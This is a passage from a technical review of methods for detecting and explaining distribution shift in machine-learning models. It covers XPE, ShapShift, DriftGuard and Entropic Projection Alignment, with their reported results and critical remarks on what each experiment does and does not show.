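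The image results also varied with the measure. Decker and colleagues removed the 5 percent of pixels that XPE ranked highest and retrained the model. On clothing images, 20 percent of the performance loss from the shift remained, compared with 96 percent on chest X-rays.

In another test, a speech model trained only on men was given recordings of women. As the share of women increased, XPE assigned more importance to the frequencies that distinguish male and female voices, while plain attribution differences hardly changed.

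The researchers introduced the shifts in all these experiments, so the experiments test whether XPE can locate a known problem. They do not measure how often an alarm based on XPE would be false.

### ShapShift

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in a model's average prediction to subgroups that have become more or less common, such as people with low incomes among those without a late payment.

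The method uses the splits in a decision tree. Suppose a tree first splits applicants by whether they have a late payment and predicts a default probability of 0.60 for those who do. For the rest, it predicts 0.20 if their income is low and 0.10 otherwise.

| | Reference data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with a late payment | 20% | 30% |
| Low income among the rest | 30% | 50% |
| Average predicted default probability | 22.4% | 28.5% |

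ShapShift changes these two shares from their old to new values in both orders and averages the effects. It attributes 4.6 percentage points of the rise to late payments and 1.5 points to low incomes among the rest.

For a model with many trees, ShapShift uses the single tree that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, it builds a separate tree to explain the change. Across 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6 percent for each type of model.

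Bewley and colleagues also checked whether ShapShift's explanations matched the effect of changing each subgroup's share. For neural networks, the median correlation was 0.998, compared with 0.875 and 0.755 for two methods based on optimal transport. These scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers reweighted the data to test ShapShift but moved individual data points to test the other two.

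A complete explanation of a prediction shift does not show whether the new predictions are right. In the harmful twin, the average prediction does not change, so there would be no shift for ShapShift to explain. Bewley and colleagues did not use ShapShift to raise alarms or measure changes in error. They note that it can explain a change in average uncertainty, which would make it useful after a confidence alarm, but their experiments cover only average predictions.

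### Choosing a repair

DriftGuard calculates attributions only after another part of the system has raised an alarm. Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026), in *DriftGuard*, designed it for models that forecast sales in shops. It works in three stages:

1. Raise an alarm when at least three of four detectors agree. One tests the inputs, and the other three use the difference between forecast and actual sales.
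2. Compare each feature's average Shapley value before and after the drift, to look for the cause.
3. Retrain the models whose forecasts have deteriorated most.

Alam and colleagues altered the sales of 20 percent of the products in a large retail dataset. Together, the four detectors found 97.8 percent of the changes, after an average of 4.2 days. Their false-positive rate was 3.2 percent. Retraining cut the forecast error from 0.192 to 0.057, close to its original level of 0.048.

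These results provide little evidence about attributions. The alarm does not use attributions, and the retraining formula ranks models by their measured increase in error. Alam and colleagues did not test the system without stage 2 or check whether the attributions found the right cause. They interpret a rise in a feature's Shapley value as a sign that the feature caused errors, but their Shapley formula explains the forecast rather than its error, so the rise may only mean that the feature now leads to higher forecasts.

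DriftGuard's alarm suits shops because they learn their actual sales within days.

Leest and colleagues choose repairs more directly, without attributions. They reproduce the current faults on labeled reference data, remove one fault at a time and estimate how much performance improves. In one simulated week, correcting a faulty payment category would have helped most, while fixing a failed join would have helped little, even though it affected many users. Their method requires good records of how the data pipeline has changed, and their main experiments covered only the case where the operator had already identified every fault.

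### Testing alarms and diagnoses on the same shifts

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, tested both abilities on the same kinds of shift. They created 292 shifts in three tabular datasets by changing the share of rows with particular values of one feature, so they knew the cause each time. Their method, EPA, reweights labeled reference data to resemble the new inputs and estimates the model's error from the result. To find the cause, it looks for the smallest set of features whose reweighting explains the shift almost as well as any other set.

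| Method | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms | Causes found in one group of shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPA | 76.5% | **5.6%** | **71%** |
| SEES-C, an earlier method | 69.6% | 10.0% | 60% |
| SEES-D, a variant of SEES-C | **79.1%** | 17.8% | 29% |

SEES-D detected more of the harmful shifts than any other method but was by far the worst at finding the cause. It also raised three times as many false alarms as EPA, so its higher detection rate does not show that it was the better detector.

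Amoukou and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, infinitely many changes could turn the reference data into the new data. EPA assumes that only a few features drive the shift, which was true by design in this test. A recession that changes income, debt and savings together could violate that assumption, and then even a method that passed this test might attribute the shift to the wrong feature.
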